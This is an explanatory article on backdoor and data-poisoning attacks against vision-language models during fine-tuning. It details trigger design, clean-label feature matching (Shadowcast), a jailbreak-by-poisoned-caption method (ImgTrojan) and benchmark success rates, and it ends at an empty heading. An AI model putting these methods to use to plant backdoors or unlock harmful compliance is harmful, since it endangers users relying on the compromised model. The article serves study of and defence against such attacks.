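# Data poisoning of vision-language models during task-specific fine-tuning, and defences against it

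## What is a vision-language model fine-tuned on, and how can that data be poisoned?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning model that processes images and text together. Some VLMs match pictures with descriptions, and others answer questions about a picture. A developer first trains the model on a very large, general collection of images and text. Someone with a narrower need, such as sorting satellite images or checking welds, then fine-tunes it by training it further on a much smaller set of examples, usually images with a question and the right answer.

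Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. Sometimes the attacker only wants the model to make more mistakes. In a backdoor attack, the model works normally until its input contains a trigger, which is a particular pattern, word, object or meaning, and then it gives the attacker's answer. Access to some of the training examples can be enough for an attack, even without access to the model.

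### Two families of model

The best-known dual encoder is CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). It has one network for images and one for text, and both turn their inputs into vectors in the same space. OpenAI trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, in batches of 32,768. In a batch of N pairs, training raises the cosine similarity of the N matching pairs and lowers that of the N² − N mismatched ones.

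Take a photograph x of a cracked weld. To classify it, the user writes one short text per class, often with a template such as "a photo of a [cls]", the example in *Progressive Visual Prompt Learning with Contrastive Feature Re-formation* (2023). Here the texts might be "a photo of a cracked weld" and "a photo of a sound weld". With f for the image encoder, g for the text encoder and t_c for the text of class c, the probability of class c is

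$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{\exp(\langle f(x),g(t_c)\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\langle f(x),g(t_j)\rangle/\tau)}$$

where ⟨·,·⟩ is cosine similarity and τ is a learned temperature. Small gaps count for a lot. If the two similarities are 0.31 and 0.27 and 1/τ is 100, the ceiling OpenAI set in training, the first class gets about 98% of the probability. The model writes nothing. Its answer is a choice from the user's list, so an attacker can only push it towards another item on that list.

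A generative VLM has no list. In LLaVA, the design that *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced, the same photograph goes through CLIP's image encoder, which yields a grid of visual features. A small projection converts these into vectors of the same size as the language model's word vectors. The language model then receives the image vectors together with the question ("Is there a crack in this weld?") and produces the answer one token, or word fragment, at a time:

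$$p(y\mid x,q)=\prod_{t=1}^{L}p_\theta(y_t\mid x,q,y_{<t})$$

During training, only the answer tokens count towards the loss, so the model learns what to say given the image and the question. An attacker can therefore try to make it produce any text, from a false "no" to a paragraph of plausible misinformation.

Newer models keep this design. The Qwen team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a vision encoder, a two-layer "merger" that compresses each 2 × 2 block of visual features into one token, and a language model. Qwen3-VL also has connections that carry features from three depths of the encoder into the language model's first three layers. Many papers call such systems multimodal large language models.

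### What each adaptation method changes

"Full fine-tuning" of a generative VLM can mean updating all the weights or updating everything except the vision encoder. LLaVA's second training stage updates the projection and the language model but keeps the vision encoder frozen. The Qwen team trained only the merger in the first stage of pre-training, then trained the vision encoder, merger and language model together. Which parts are trained affects where a backdoor could be.

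Storing a complete new copy of a large model for every task is expensive. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze the original weights and trained a small addition. For a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, they used

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

where B is d × s, A is s × k, and the rank s is much smaller than d or k. B starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the original model. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, and its rank-8 addition has 65,536, or 0.4% as many. On the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the file saved per task from 350 GB to 35 MB. After training, the owner can add BA into W₀, and from then on the model has no separate part to inspect or remove.

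People who adapt LLaVA mix these options. *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) trained the connector's own weights and added LoRA matrices to a frozen language model. *SVIT* (2023) trained the connector and the language model together, updating the language model either fully or through LoRA.

Even an update as small as LoRA's can contain a backdoor. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025) used LoRA in every experiment in *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*. Across two generative VLMs and four datasets, with a tenth of the training samples poisoned, their backdoors worked on 76.6% to 99.9% of the test inputs that carried the trigger.

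Prompt tuning leaves the model's original weights unchanged and learns a few input vectors. CoOp, the standard example for dual encoders, replaces the fixed words around a class name with vectors learned from the task's examples.

Few-shot adapters build a classifier from a handful of labelled images per class, the support set. Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, set out the main variants. The simplest averages the image vectors of each class and compares a new image with those averages, which involves no training whatever. Linear probing trains a linear classifier on the image vectors, and CLIP-Adapter trains two small feature adapters. LP++ combines image and text evidence in the score

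$$S_c = f(x)^\top(w_c+\alpha_c\, t_c)$$

where t_c now stands for the class text's vector, and the class vector w_c and the weight α_c are both learned. The encoders, and so t_c, stay as they were. That gives the pre-trained meaning of the class name some pull against a bad support image, although the strength of that pull, α_c, comes from the same support set that the attacker may have altered.

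### The training loss, clean and poisoned

All the methods that train something fit one formula. The task set holds N triples (x_i, q_i, y_i) of image, question and answer. For a dual encoder the "question" is the fixed list of class texts and the answer is a class. Write θ for whatever the method trains (all the weights, the LoRA matrices or the prompt vectors), F_θ for the model, and ℓ for the loss on a single sample. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises

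$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(F_\theta(x_i,q_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Now an attacker alters a subset P of K = rN samples. K is the poison count and r the poison rate. The trainer, who knows nothing of this, minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pois}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{i\notin P}\ell\big(F_\theta(x_i,q_i),y_i\big)+\sum_{i\in P}\ell\big(F_\theta(\tilde x_i,\tilde q_i),\tilde y_i\big)\Big]$$

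The tildes mark what the attacker may have changed: the image, the question, the answer or some combination. In the simplest backdoor, the attacker adds a trigger to the image, replaces the answer with a target answer and leaves the question unchanged. The training code handles both sums identically, because it averages over a set of files and cannot distinguish those in P from the rest.

Published versions of this equation differ in ways that can mislead. Rong and colleagues describe altering a fraction r of the existing samples, but in their formula the model trains on the full clean set plus the poisoned copies. Read literally, that makes N + K samples, so a nominal 10% rate is really 9.1%. *TCAP* (Liu, Fang and Cong, 2026), a paper on detecting poisoned samples, averages the clean and poisoned losses separately and adds the two averages. With 980 clean samples and 20 poisoned ones, each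 poisoned sample would then weigh 49 times as much as a clean one. This is probably shorthand. An attacker who controls only data cannot control how the trainer weights the loss, so the version above, with one average over all samples, is the one that matches that attacker.

### Twenty photographs in a thousand

Suppose a plant operator fine-tunes a generative VLM to check welds, using 1,000 inspection photographs bought from a contractor, each with a question and an answer. Someone at the contractor takes 20 photographs of cracked welds, adds the same small mark to each and changes the answer to "no defect". Here N = 1,000, K = 20 and r = 2%. If training makes three passes over the set, the model processes 3,000 samples, counting repeats, and 60 of them are poisoned.

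The other photographs train the model to classify cracks as defects, while the 20 train it to classify a crack with the mark as not a defect. These examples conflict only if the model ignores the mark, so it can lower its loss on both groups by learning to use the mark.

The operator tests the result on 200 fresh photographs, and the model gets 184 right. That 92% is its clean performance: the score on ordinary inputs with no attack. None of the 200 carries the mark, so the test exercises only the behaviour that the honest samples taught. Months later the attacker puts the mark on a cracked weld before an inspection, and the model passes it. If it would pass 90 out of 100 such welds, the attack success rate (ASR) is 90%. (The figures in this example are invented. Whether 20 samples would be enough is an empirical matter, and it depends on the trigger, the model and the size of the set.)

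Attack success rate (ASR) can be misleading when the attacker's target is also a common answer from an unpoisoned model. An unpoisoned model will also answer "no defect" for a sound weld with the mark, so ASR should be measured only on cracked welds with the mark. The baseline is how often the model misses cracked welds without it. Rong and colleagues avoided the problem by training the model to output a fixed phrase that no normal answer would contain. This makes ASR easier to measure, but a real attacker would be unlikely to choose such a noticeable output.

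If the operator had kept back 200 of the contractor's 1,000 photographs for testing, about four of them would have been poisoned. The model would answer "no defect" on those four, matching their false labels, so the backdoor would slightly raise the test score.

In real experiments too, a poisoned model can score well on a buyer's clean tests and still respond to the attacker's trigger. Rong and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA on 6,218 science questions, a tenth of them poisoned. The model scored 91.72% on clean test questions, and the attack success rate (ASR) was 97.32%. Liu and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment on Qwen3-VL-8B, with the same 10% poisoning rate but a different trigger, and got a clean score of 96.58% and an ASR of 86.17%. After they filtered out most of the poison and retrained, the clean score was 96.68%, so the backdoor had barely lowered the accuracy a buyer could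 measure.

Clean performance on question answering is usually measured by accuracy. For captioning, both groups used CIDEr, which scores how closely a caption agrees with human-written ones and is not a percentage of correct answers.

Both papers poisoned 10% of the set, five times the rate in the weld example. The difference in count is larger, with about 622 poisoned science questions compared with 20 photographs. Twenty altered photographs are 2% of a set of 1,000 but 0.02% of a set of 100,000. If a report gives only the rate or only the count, readers have to guess which one made the attack work.

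### What the attacker controls

Poisoning is easy to confuse with three neighbouring problems.

In an adversarial input attack, the attacker leaves the model intact and alters what it receives after deployment. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, write this as a search for a small change δ that makes F(X + δ; θ) go wrong while the weights θ stay fixed. Poisoning changes θ, and the trigger works later only because the model learned to respond to it during training. Most of the attack literature is about adversarial inputs. Of the 65 works whose experiments Jain and colleagues tabulated, 11 target training. Attackers can sometimes craft adversarial inputs without access to the target model's parameters or gradients. Jain and colleagues describe images that researchers optimised against other vision encoders and that still misled Google's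 Bard. Rong and colleagues point out that a customer of a fine-tuning service lacks such access, but their claim that adversarial inputs typically need it is too strong as a general rule.

A customer may also deliberately train a harmful model, perhaps by uploading examples that teach it to comply with dangerous requests. This harms the provider and the public, whereas in the weld example the customer is the victim. Papers on fine-tuning services often use phrases like "malicious fine-tuning" for both cases, and it is not always clear from them who is deceiving whom. The distinction matters for defence because only an honest customer will help to look for poison.

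The third related threat is an attacker who trains the model and hands it over finished. This attacker can rewrite the loss, choose which layers to change and test the backdoor before delivery, so a successful attack is weak evidence of what 20 altered files can do. An attacker may also compromise just one component, and Jain and colleagues report an attack that plants a backdoor in a vision encoder which other developers then build into their own models. A LLaVA-style recipe never updates the encoder, so fine-tuning on clean data would leave the backdoored weights unchanged.

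Jain and colleagues classify attackers by what they know, from white-box (everything) to black-box (queries only). For poisoning, it is more useful to ask what attackers control, which can be much less than what they know. Lai and colleagues, for example, assume an attacker who knows all the data and the whole model but can alter at most T support samples. Jain and colleagues' table of training attacks also lists the same data-poisoning method, Shadowcast, under white-box, grey-box and black-box.

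### How poison could reach a small task set

Recent papers on generative VLMs mention fine-tuning as a service most often as the route for poisoning. A provider trains its model on data that a customer uploads, and the customer needs no access to the weights. Rong and colleagues say that this data is often user-provided or crowdsourced and that the provider has little or no control over it. Liu and colleagues start from the same premise. Both groups assume that an attacker can tamper with the data. They poisoned public benchmark datasets themselves and report no incident in which an outsider poisoned a paying customer's data. Lai and colleagues likewise assume that support images come from "diverse and potentially untrustworthy sources". The dishonest contractor in the weld example is also an assumption.

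Published accounts show that developers routinely train vision-language models on data produced by other people or by other models. LLaVA's makers took 595,000 image-text pairs from the public CC3M dataset for the first training stage. For the second, they used images from the public COCO dataset and had OpenAI's text-only models write 158,000 questions and answers from the existing captions and object labels. The only human annotations they made while collecting this second set were a few seed examples. *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* merged its own data with the 665,000 samples that LLaVA-1.5's developers had used for fine-tuning. The Qwen team scraped images and text from the web, had an earlier Qwen model rewrite the captions, and labelled 30 million images for text recognition with no human annotation.

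An attacker could tamper with this data at the website that hosts an image, in a shared dataset before it is downloaded, or through the model that writes the answers, though none of this is evidence that anyone has done so. Most of these datasets contain far more than a thousand photographs, but a small task-specific dataset built from such sources is vulnerable in the same ways. The people hired to take and label its new pictures could also poison it.

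## How does a hidden trigger get into a fine-tuned model?

In the weld example, 20 marked photographs out of 1,000 teach the model to base its answer on a small mark even when a crack is present. The operator's training code is ordinary, so the cause must be how training determines the influence of each feature in a photograph on the model's answer.

### How training builds the shortcut

A model with a single score is enough to show the mechanism. Let h(x) be the vector that the image encoder produces for photograph x. The model answers "no defect" with probability p = σ(w·h(x)), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and w is the vector of weights that fine-tuning adjusts. Set y = 1 if the training label is "no defect" and y = 0 if it is "defect". One step of gradient descent with step size η changes w by

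$$\Delta w=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i-p_i)\,h(x_i)$$

Each photograph pulls w along its own vector, in proportion to the model's current error on that photograph.

Adding the mark changes a photograph's vector from h(x) to h(x) + δ, so training on a poisoned photograph shifts w along both h(x) and δ. The shift along h(x) makes the model more likely to pass any cracked weld, but correctly labelled cracked welds shift w the opposite way. The shift along δ makes the model more likely to pass anything with the mark, and nothing opposes it because no clean photograph contains the mark. Over many steps, the shifts along h(x) largely cancel while those along δ accumulate, until w·δ outweighs the evidence of the crack. If the vectors of ordinary photographs have almost no component along δ, their scores barely change as w grows in that direction, so the model still performs well on clean photographs.

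Twenty samples also have more influence than their 2% share suggests. Suppose the model already gives the right answer 95% probability on each of the 980 honest photographs. Their errors add up to 980 × 0.05 = 49. On the 20 poisoned ones it gives "no defect" only 5%, so their errors add up to 20 × 0.95 = 19. That is 28% of the total error from 2% of the samples, and all of it includes a pull along δ. (These figures are invented too.)

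A real VLM is far from linear, but the same reasoning applies. One difference is that a VLM predicts one token at a time, so when every poisoned answer is the same sentence, the trigger mainly has to change the first few words. The model can then predict the rest from those words, whatever the picture shows. This doesn't help an attack that needs a different false answer for every picture.

In *TrojVLM*, Lyu, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested how much of an image a trained backdoor uses. Their model inserted the attacker's text into its caption whenever a small patch appeared in the image. They set all the image tokens to zero except the 1% that contained the patch, and the attack success rate stayed high, so the model didn't need the rest of the image to produce the attacker's text.

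The shortcut can form only if the trigger changes the vectors that reach the trainable part of the model. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *VL-Trojan*, encountered this problem with OpenFlamingo, a generative VLM. They froze the image encoder and language model and trained only the modules that connect them. The frozen encoder gave patched and unpatched images nearly the same vector, so δ, in the notation above, was close to zero. The connecting modules therefore had to learn two different answers for almost identical inputs.

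They designed the patch around the encoder, optimising it to move each image's vector far from its original position and to move the vectors of all poisoned images towards one another. Roughly, the first property makes δ large and the second makes it consistent. With 0.25% of the training set poisoned (about 58 samples), an ordinary patch reached an ASR of 0.66% on COCO captioning. Optimising only for distance gave 88.96%, only for clustering 16.64%, and for both 96.68%. Most of the attack's strength therefore came from making the trigger change the frozen encoder's output. In their main experiment, which also added a text trigger, 116 poisoned samples gave an ASR of 99.82%, against 37.30% for the best of the earlier methods they tried.

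### What can serve as a trigger

The oldest kind of trigger is a local patch, a small block of pixels that the attacker pastes onto the image, as in TrojVLM. Other attacks spread the trigger over the whole picture by mixing in a second image at low strength, adding a regular wave, or adding faint noise. *Phantasia* (Tran and Nguyen, 2026) uses noise because cameras produce it naturally, so a triggered image looks unremarkable. However, an honest user's grainy photograph could resemble the trigger and activate the backdoor by accident. An attacker can also use one particular unaltered picture as the trigger, as in ImgTrojan.

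In a generative VLM, the question can also carry the trigger, which may be a rare word, an innocuous extra sentence, or a way of marking up words by their part of speech. The attacker must then get that text into the prompt. The plant operator writes the questions about the welds, so a text trigger would be useless to the dishonest contractor unless the operator happened to type it. A hosted assistant that accepts questions from anyone is much more exposed to this attack.

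Some attacks combine a visual and a textual trigger, neither of which is meant to work alone. Requiring both should make accidental activation rarer, though the benchmark results below show that a model can learn something different from what the attacker designed.

A trigger can also depend on meaning. *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (2025) introduced BadSem, in which the trigger is a mismatch between image and text, such as a question that gives an object the wrong colour or names the wrong object. The image and the question each look normal on their own. On four VLMs and two datasets, the attack reached a near-perfect ASR and left performance on clean data unchanged. As with a rare-word trigger, somebody has to include the mismatch in a question, but an honest user could also do so by mistake.

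A physical trigger is an object in front of the camera, as in BadVLMDriver, an attack on VLMs that make driving decisions. After deployment, the attacker needs access only to the scene, not to the image file or the prompt. The same is true of someone who can put a mark on a real weld. Unlike a patch pasted into an image, a physical trigger has to work at different distances and angles and in different light.

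### What the trigger can make the model do

An attacker can make the model insert fixed text, such as an advertisement or a link, into an otherwise correct answer. TrojVLM does this with a word, a sentence or a web address. A refusal is also fixed text, but it replaces the answer and so denies the user the service. Wrong answers range from a single changed word, such as "banana" for a car in an otherwise correct description, to a whole answer that fits a different picture. The false "no defect" is close to the single-word change.

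Unsafe compliance means that the trigger switches off the model's refusals. In *ImgTrojan*, Tao, Zhong and colleagues (2024) achieved this indirectly. They took training pairs in which a user asks for a description of a picture, and replaced the description with a jailbreak prompt, which is text meant to get round a chatbot's safety training. When asked to describe that picture, the fine-tuned model recited the jailbreak prompt. The attacker first asks for the description, which puts the prompt into the conversation, and then makes the harmful request.

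Here the attacker is also the later user, and the harm falls on the provider and the public.

Tao and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on 9,198 captioned images. With 92 of them poisoned, the model complied with 83.5% of the harmful test requests, compared with 8.8% after fine-tuning on clean captions and 21.6% for LLaVA before any fine-tuning. The paper's subtitle advertises a jailbreak with one image. A single poisoned pair did give an ASR of 60.0% with one of the two jailbreak prompts they tried, but it gave 0.0% with the other. (Their table of dataset sizes also prints fractions as percentages: it lists 92 images out of 9,198 as 0.01%, when the true figure is 1%.)

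Tao and colleagues tested only harmful requests that had already succeeded with at least one of their baseline attacks, which favours a high attack success rate (ASR). When they skipped the description step and made the harmful request directly, the ASR fell from 83.5% to 20.3%, about the rate of the original LLaVA. The poisoning mostly taught the model to memorise a caption, and the jailbreak prompt in that caption then made it comply. The model dates from 2023 and the prompts were public, so the exact rates are out of date. But the route, in which training teaches a model to produce text that later steers it, doesn't depend on that model or those prompts.

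Phantasia has a different goal: an answer that fits the picture and is still wrong. Fixed phrases are easy to spot. Tran and Nguyen adapted a filter that deletes words which make a sentence improbable, and TrojVLM's ASR dropped from 98.2% to 1.8%. In their own attack, the trigger changes the question that the model answers. With τ for the noise, q for the user's question and q* for one that the attacker chose in advance, the aim is

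$$F(x+\tau,\,q)=F(x,\,q^{*})$$

A user might ask what a person in the photograph is holding and get a correct description of the picture's main colours instead. The answer varies with the picture, so no phrase recurs. The shortcut also changes, because the noise now predicts a switch of task rather than a particular answer. The model still has to use the image to answer.

To train this behaviour, Tran and Nguyen made two copies of the model. They trained a "teacher" on triggered images paired with the attacker's question and the correct answer to it. Then they trained a "student", the model they would release, to give the same answers when it received the triggered image and the user's question. Besides the ordinary loss on the answer's words, two loss terms trained the student to match the teacher's attention over the image and its probabilities for each token. Half of the fine-tuning set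 was poisoned.

Phantasia's ASR was 73.07% with the BLIP model on the OK-VQA question set. This figure is based on BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. Most of the other attacks in this section are scored by counting exact phrases, so their ASRs aren't comparable with Phantasia's. In the captioning test, the attacker's task was to write an advertising slogan for the picture, and two good slogans for one picture can have little in common. An automatic judge found that 100% of the outputs did this, but the BERTScore-based ASR on the Flickr8k dataset was 20.42%.

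### Twelve attacks under one set-up

Most of these papers are hard to compare because they use different models, metrics and poison rates. *BackdoorVLM*, a November 2025 benchmark, ran twelve attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B under the same conditions. Three of the attacks used text triggers, five used images and four combined the two. The training set contained 20,000 clean samples of captions, questions and dialogues and, by default, 200 poisoned ones, a rate of about 1%. The researchers trained the language model and the projection but kept the vision encoder frozen, as LLaVA's developers had done.

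They tested five goals. "Targeted refusal" replaces the answer with a fixed refusal, "malicious injection" adds a fixed sentence to the end, and "jailbreak" makes the model comply with harmful requests. "Concept substitution" turned cars into bananas, and "perceptual hijack" made the model answer as if every picture were the Mona Lisa. Here are the ASRs for five of the attacks, in per cent, with LLaVA first and Qwen second:

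| Trigger | Refusal | Injection | Jailbreak | Concept | Hijack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100.0 / 99.9 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 99.7 / 100.0 | 73.0 / 77.5 | 98.4 / 99.0 |
| Small patch | 0.0 / 5.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 32.3 / 37.2 | 17.1 / 19.9 | 0.6 / 3.0 |
| Faint second image | 97.3 / 64.3 | 93.5 / 29.9 | 95.4 / 69.0 | 70.2 / 36.3 | 93.8 / 72.2 |
| One whole picture (ImgTrojan) | 99.9 / 94.9 | not tested | 99.7 / 100.0 | not tested | 98.9 / 79.1 |
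| Rare word and patch | 100.0 / 100.0 | 99.2 / 99.9 | 99.9 / 99.6 | 77.5 / 38.8 | 98.7 / 98.5 |

Two hundred poisoned samples were enough for a trigger word to control both LLaVA and Qwen almost completely. A small image patch failed with that many samples but became effective at a poisoning rate of about 5%. Patterns that covered the whole image worked much better than the patch, and better on LLaVA than on Qwen. Concept substitution was the hardest goal for nearly every trigger, because the model must replace one idea in an answer that is different each time. Fixed wording therefore helps the attacker less than it does with a refusal.

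The patch only slightly increased the jailbreak rate. The LLaVA model trained with it complied with 32.3% of harmful requests when the patch was present and 26.1% when it was absent. Its training set paired harmful requests that had the patch with compliant answers, and those without it with refusals. If the model barely detects the patch, these two groups of examples contradict each other, which is the conflict Liang and colleagues described, and the model learns a mixture of complying and refusing.

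With the rare word, by contrast, LLaVA complied with 99.7% of triggered requests and 0.0% of the others. The original LLaVA had complied with 35.6%. The attacker's data included refusals of requests without the trigger, so a buyer who tested the poisoned model's safety would have found it improved. *BackdoorVLM* counted a jailbreak as successful if the answer opened with a set compliant phrase, so the 99.7% does not measure how harmful the answers were.

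Accuracy on ordinary visual questions was about 75.2% for the poisoned LLaVA models and 76.7% for the clean one. This drop can't be attributed to the poison, because the "clean" model is LLaVA before any fine-tuning, and training on 20,000 unpoisoned samples might have lowered accuracy as much. A copy fine-tuned without the poison would have shown whether the poison was responsible.

### Why words beat patches

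When the poisoned samples contained both a trigger word and an image trigger, the models mostly learned to respond to the word. In all the combined refusal attacks that *BackdoorVLM* could test, the word alone succeeded 99.8% to 100% of the time, and the image trigger alone succeeded 0.0% of the time. For concept substitution, where the picture matters more, adding the image trigger to the word made more difference. One attack on LLaVA succeeded 47.7% of the time with the word alone, 8.3% with the image trigger alone and 62.5% with both.

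The update rule above explains this. Every poisoned sample contains both triggers, and either would be enough to predict the target. Once the model has learned the easier one, its error on the poisoned samples is close to zero, so the updates that would teach it the other are also close to zero. The benchmark confirmed over five passes through the data that training for longer doesn't help.

The researchers could make the models require both the patch and the word by adding counterexamples, which had only one of the triggers and a normal answer. With VL-Trojan's triggers, the rate at which the word alone produced refusals on LLaVA fell from 100% to 9.3%, while the rate for the combination stayed high at 98.8%. With a simple patch in place of the optimised one, the word alone still produced refusals 79.1% of the time, and the combination only 81.7%. The simple patch barely changes the frozen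 encoder's output, so the model cannot learn to require it.

*BackdoorVLM* attributes the imbalance to VLMs generally weighting language above vision. It could also come from the benchmark's default set-up, in which a rare word goes straight into the part of the model being trained, while a patch first passes through a frozen encoder. The benchmark reports no test of the combined triggers with an unfrozen encoder, so its results can't separate the two explanations.

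Text triggers aren't always effective. When Liang and colleagues used a text trigger alone, at a poisoning rate of 0.25%, its attack success rate was 0.96%. They attribute this to the low poisoning rate. But they also froze the language model, whereas BackdoorVLM trained it, so either the low rate or the frozen model could be responsible.

### Which parts of the model can hold a backdoor

*BackdoorVLM* raised the poisoning rate to 5%, used the simple patch as the trigger and varied which components were trained. The refusal attack succeeded at least 99.3% of the time in every case, including when only the vision encoder or only the language model was trained. LoRA did not prevent the attacks. When it was applied to the language model and projection, the success rates were 99.5% for refusals and 93.6% for perceptual hijack, compared with 99.3% and 59.5% under full training of the same parts.

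The best component to train for a backdoor depends on the attack's goal. Perceptual hijack, which replaces what the model sees, succeeded 85.6% of the time when only the vision encoder was trained and 45.7% when only the language model was. Concept substitution, which replaces a word, succeeded 41.4% of the time with the encoder alone and 64.0% with the language model alone. According to the benchmark's summary, success rises for every goal as training extends to the language model, but its hijack figures don't match this.

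Tao and colleagues ran a similar test for ImgTrojan, but also trained LLaVA's small projection by itself, which the benchmark never did. This gave ASRs of 8.8% and 22.3% for their two jailbreak prompts, no higher than for models without poison. Training four middle layers of the language model gave 62.7% and 65.2%. They concluded that the backdoor cannot form in the connection between image and text.

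Training only the module that connects the image encoder to the language model can still implant a backdoor. Lyu and colleagues did this with BLIP-2 and reached attack success rates between 97.5% and 99.7%. BLIP-2's connector is itself a transformer, far more capable than LLaVA's projection, and it had to produce only a short inserted text, whereas ImgTrojan needed a whole prompt. The operator of the weld-checking model therefore can't rule out a backdoor by freezing one component, although a very small trainable part may lack the capacity to learn a complicated one.

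### Does the attacker need to control the training?

Papers usually state what kind of attacker they assume. The table lists this assumption for the attacks above and for three related ones that *BackdoorVLM* classifies.

| Attack | Trigger | Goal | What the attacker is assumed to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImgTrojan | One particular picture | Unsafe compliance | Data |
| VL-Trojan | Optimised patch and text | Wrong answer | Data, with knowledge of the image encoder |
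| BadVLMDriver | Physical object | Changed driving decision | Disputed |
| TrojVLM, VLOOD | Patch | Inserted text | Data and training |
| BadToken | Image pattern | Wrong answer or inserted text | Data and training |
| BadVision | Image pattern | Answer about another picture | Data and training |
| Phantasia | Faint noise | Answer to another question | Data and training |

The last column describes the attacker in the threat model, and an attack may need less than that attacker has. The extra power can be written as a single number. If the trainer minimises

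$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}[\ell]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{poisoned}}[\ell]$$

then an attacker who runs the training can choose λ, or replace the second loss with a different one. An attacker who only supplies data has to accept the ratio of poisoned to clean samples, which for 200 and 20,000 is λ = 0.01. (BackdoorVLM gives λ = 1 for such attackers, which is correct only if the formula sums over samples instead of averaging each group.)

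TrojVLM is the clearest case of an attack that probably needs less control over training than Lyu and colleagues assume. They add a term to the loss that keeps each predicted word close in meaning to the correct one. Without this term, the attack success rate was still 96.1% to 98.4%, compared with 97.5% to 98.8% for the full method on the same datasets. Removing it lowered the CIDEr score for the rest of the caption by 2.3 to 5.9 points. The poisoned data therefore seems to account for most of the attack's success, while the added term mainly preserves caption quality. This is uncertain because their formula for the ordinary loss also averages the clean and poisoned samples separately. If they implemented it as written, even the reduced version gave poisoned samples more weight than an attacker who controls only the data could.

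Phantasia also shows that an attacker doesn't need to control the loss to make a model give an answer that fits the context. Tran and Nguyen trained the same models on clean and poisoned pairs with the ordinary loss and no teacher. This version reached 72.66% on OK-VQA and 41.05% on LLaVA, compared with 73.07% and 43.12% for the full method. The attack may well require a lot of poisoned data, since half the data was poisoned in both versions, and an honest customer is unlikely to upload such a set by accident.

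In the BackdoorVLM comparison, giving the attacker control of training also did little to raise the success rate. BadToken triggered refusals 99.9% of the time, compared with 100% for ordinary LoRA training of the same components. BadVision's perceptual hijack succeeded 52.7% of the time, compared with 85.6% for ordinary training of the encoder, though BadVision preserved question-answering accuracy slightly better.

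The dispute over BadVLMDriver comes from confusing the attacker's position with what the attack requires. *BackdoorVLM* lists it as a data-level attack, while Tran and Nguyen group it with attacks by a malicious provider who distributes a finished model. Both descriptions can be true, because a provider who controls everything may still plant the backdoor using only poisoned samples. Someone with access only to the data could also, in principle, supply BadSem's trigger, which is a pairing of image and text. BadSem's high ASR shows that models can learn such a trigger, but it doesn't show whether an outsider could get it into somebody else's training run.

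For VL-Trojan, by contrast, "data only" understates what the image trigger needs. Liang and colleagues don't interfere with the training, but they optimise the patch on the victim's own image encoder. When they optimised it on three other encoders, the attack success rate for the patch alone fell from 99.94% to 1.10%, 0.68% and 64.62%. Adding the text trigger brought all three back above 97%, but the attacker then needs access to the prompt. In practice, the victim's encoder may be easy to get, because OpenFlamingo and LLaVA both use published CLIP encoders. An attacker who knows which public model a customer is fine-tuning can download its encoder.

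## Can poisoned examples look correct to a reviewer?

Each of the 20 marked photographs in the weld example shows a cracked weld with the answer "no defect", so an inspector who compared every photograph with its answer would find all 20. Checking 1,000 photographs at ten seconds each would take less than three hours. Most of the attacks in the previous section leave similar mistakes in the training set, such as a refusal after a harmless question or a jailbreak prompt where a caption should be.

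Clean-label poisoned examples look correct to a reviewer because the text accurately describes what a person sees in the image. The attacker alters the image so that the model's encoder produces the features of something else.

### Matching the features of another concept

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024) describe their attack, Shadowcast, as the first stealthy poisoning attack on generative VLMs. They note that earlier attacks on dual encoders paired images with the wrong text.

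The attacker chooses two concepts. The "original" concept is what users will later show the model, and the "destination" concept is what the attacker wants it to describe instead. For the welds, the original concept is a cracked weld and the destination is a sound one. The attacker takes a photograph x_d of a sound weld, with a truthful text, and a photograph x_o of a cracked weld. They then search for a poisoned image x_p that solves

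$$\min_{x_p}\ \lVert f(x_p)-f(x_o)\rVert_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert x_p-x_d\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon$$

Here f is the image encoder. The first expression is the Euclidean distance between two feature vectors, and the second is the largest change to any single colour value. The limit on that change is ε, which Xu and colleagues set to 8/255. On a scale from 0 to 255, a value of 120 can then move only between 112 and 128, so x_p still looks like the sound weld.

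In an invented example, an encoder has just two features and places the photograph of the sound weld at (0.9, 0.1) and that of the cracked weld at (0.2, 0.8), a distance of 0.99. The search might move the sound weld's photograph to (0.25, 0.75), which is 0.07 from the cracked weld. Small changes to the pixels can move it this far because even a 300 × 300 pixel picture has 270,000 colour values, and the attacker chooses the direction of every change.

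The operator's model trains on a vector close to a cracked weld's, paired with the answer "no defect", and learns to give that answer for similar vectors. When an ordinary photograph of a cracked weld later produces such a vector, the model answers "no defect". The attack needs no trigger, so the attacker doesn't have to alter the weld or the photograph after training.

Xu and colleagues mainly attacked LLaVA-1.5-7B. They trained its language model with LoRA and kept the vision encoder frozen. This helps the attacker because the encoder that processes the poisoned images during training is the same one the attacker used to make them. If the trainer also updated the encoder, it could become less similar to the attacker's version as training went on.

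Correctly labelled examples of the original concept should also weaken the attack. Each correctly labelled photograph of a cracked weld has features close to those of the poisoned images but the opposite answer, whereas in the trigger backdoor no clean example contradicted the link between the mark and the attacker's answer. The clean data in *Shadowcast* consisted of 3,500 general image descriptions and probably included few pictures of the concepts under attack. A weld-inspection set would contain many cracked welds, and the attacker might need many more poisoned samples to outweigh them.

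### False labels and false stories

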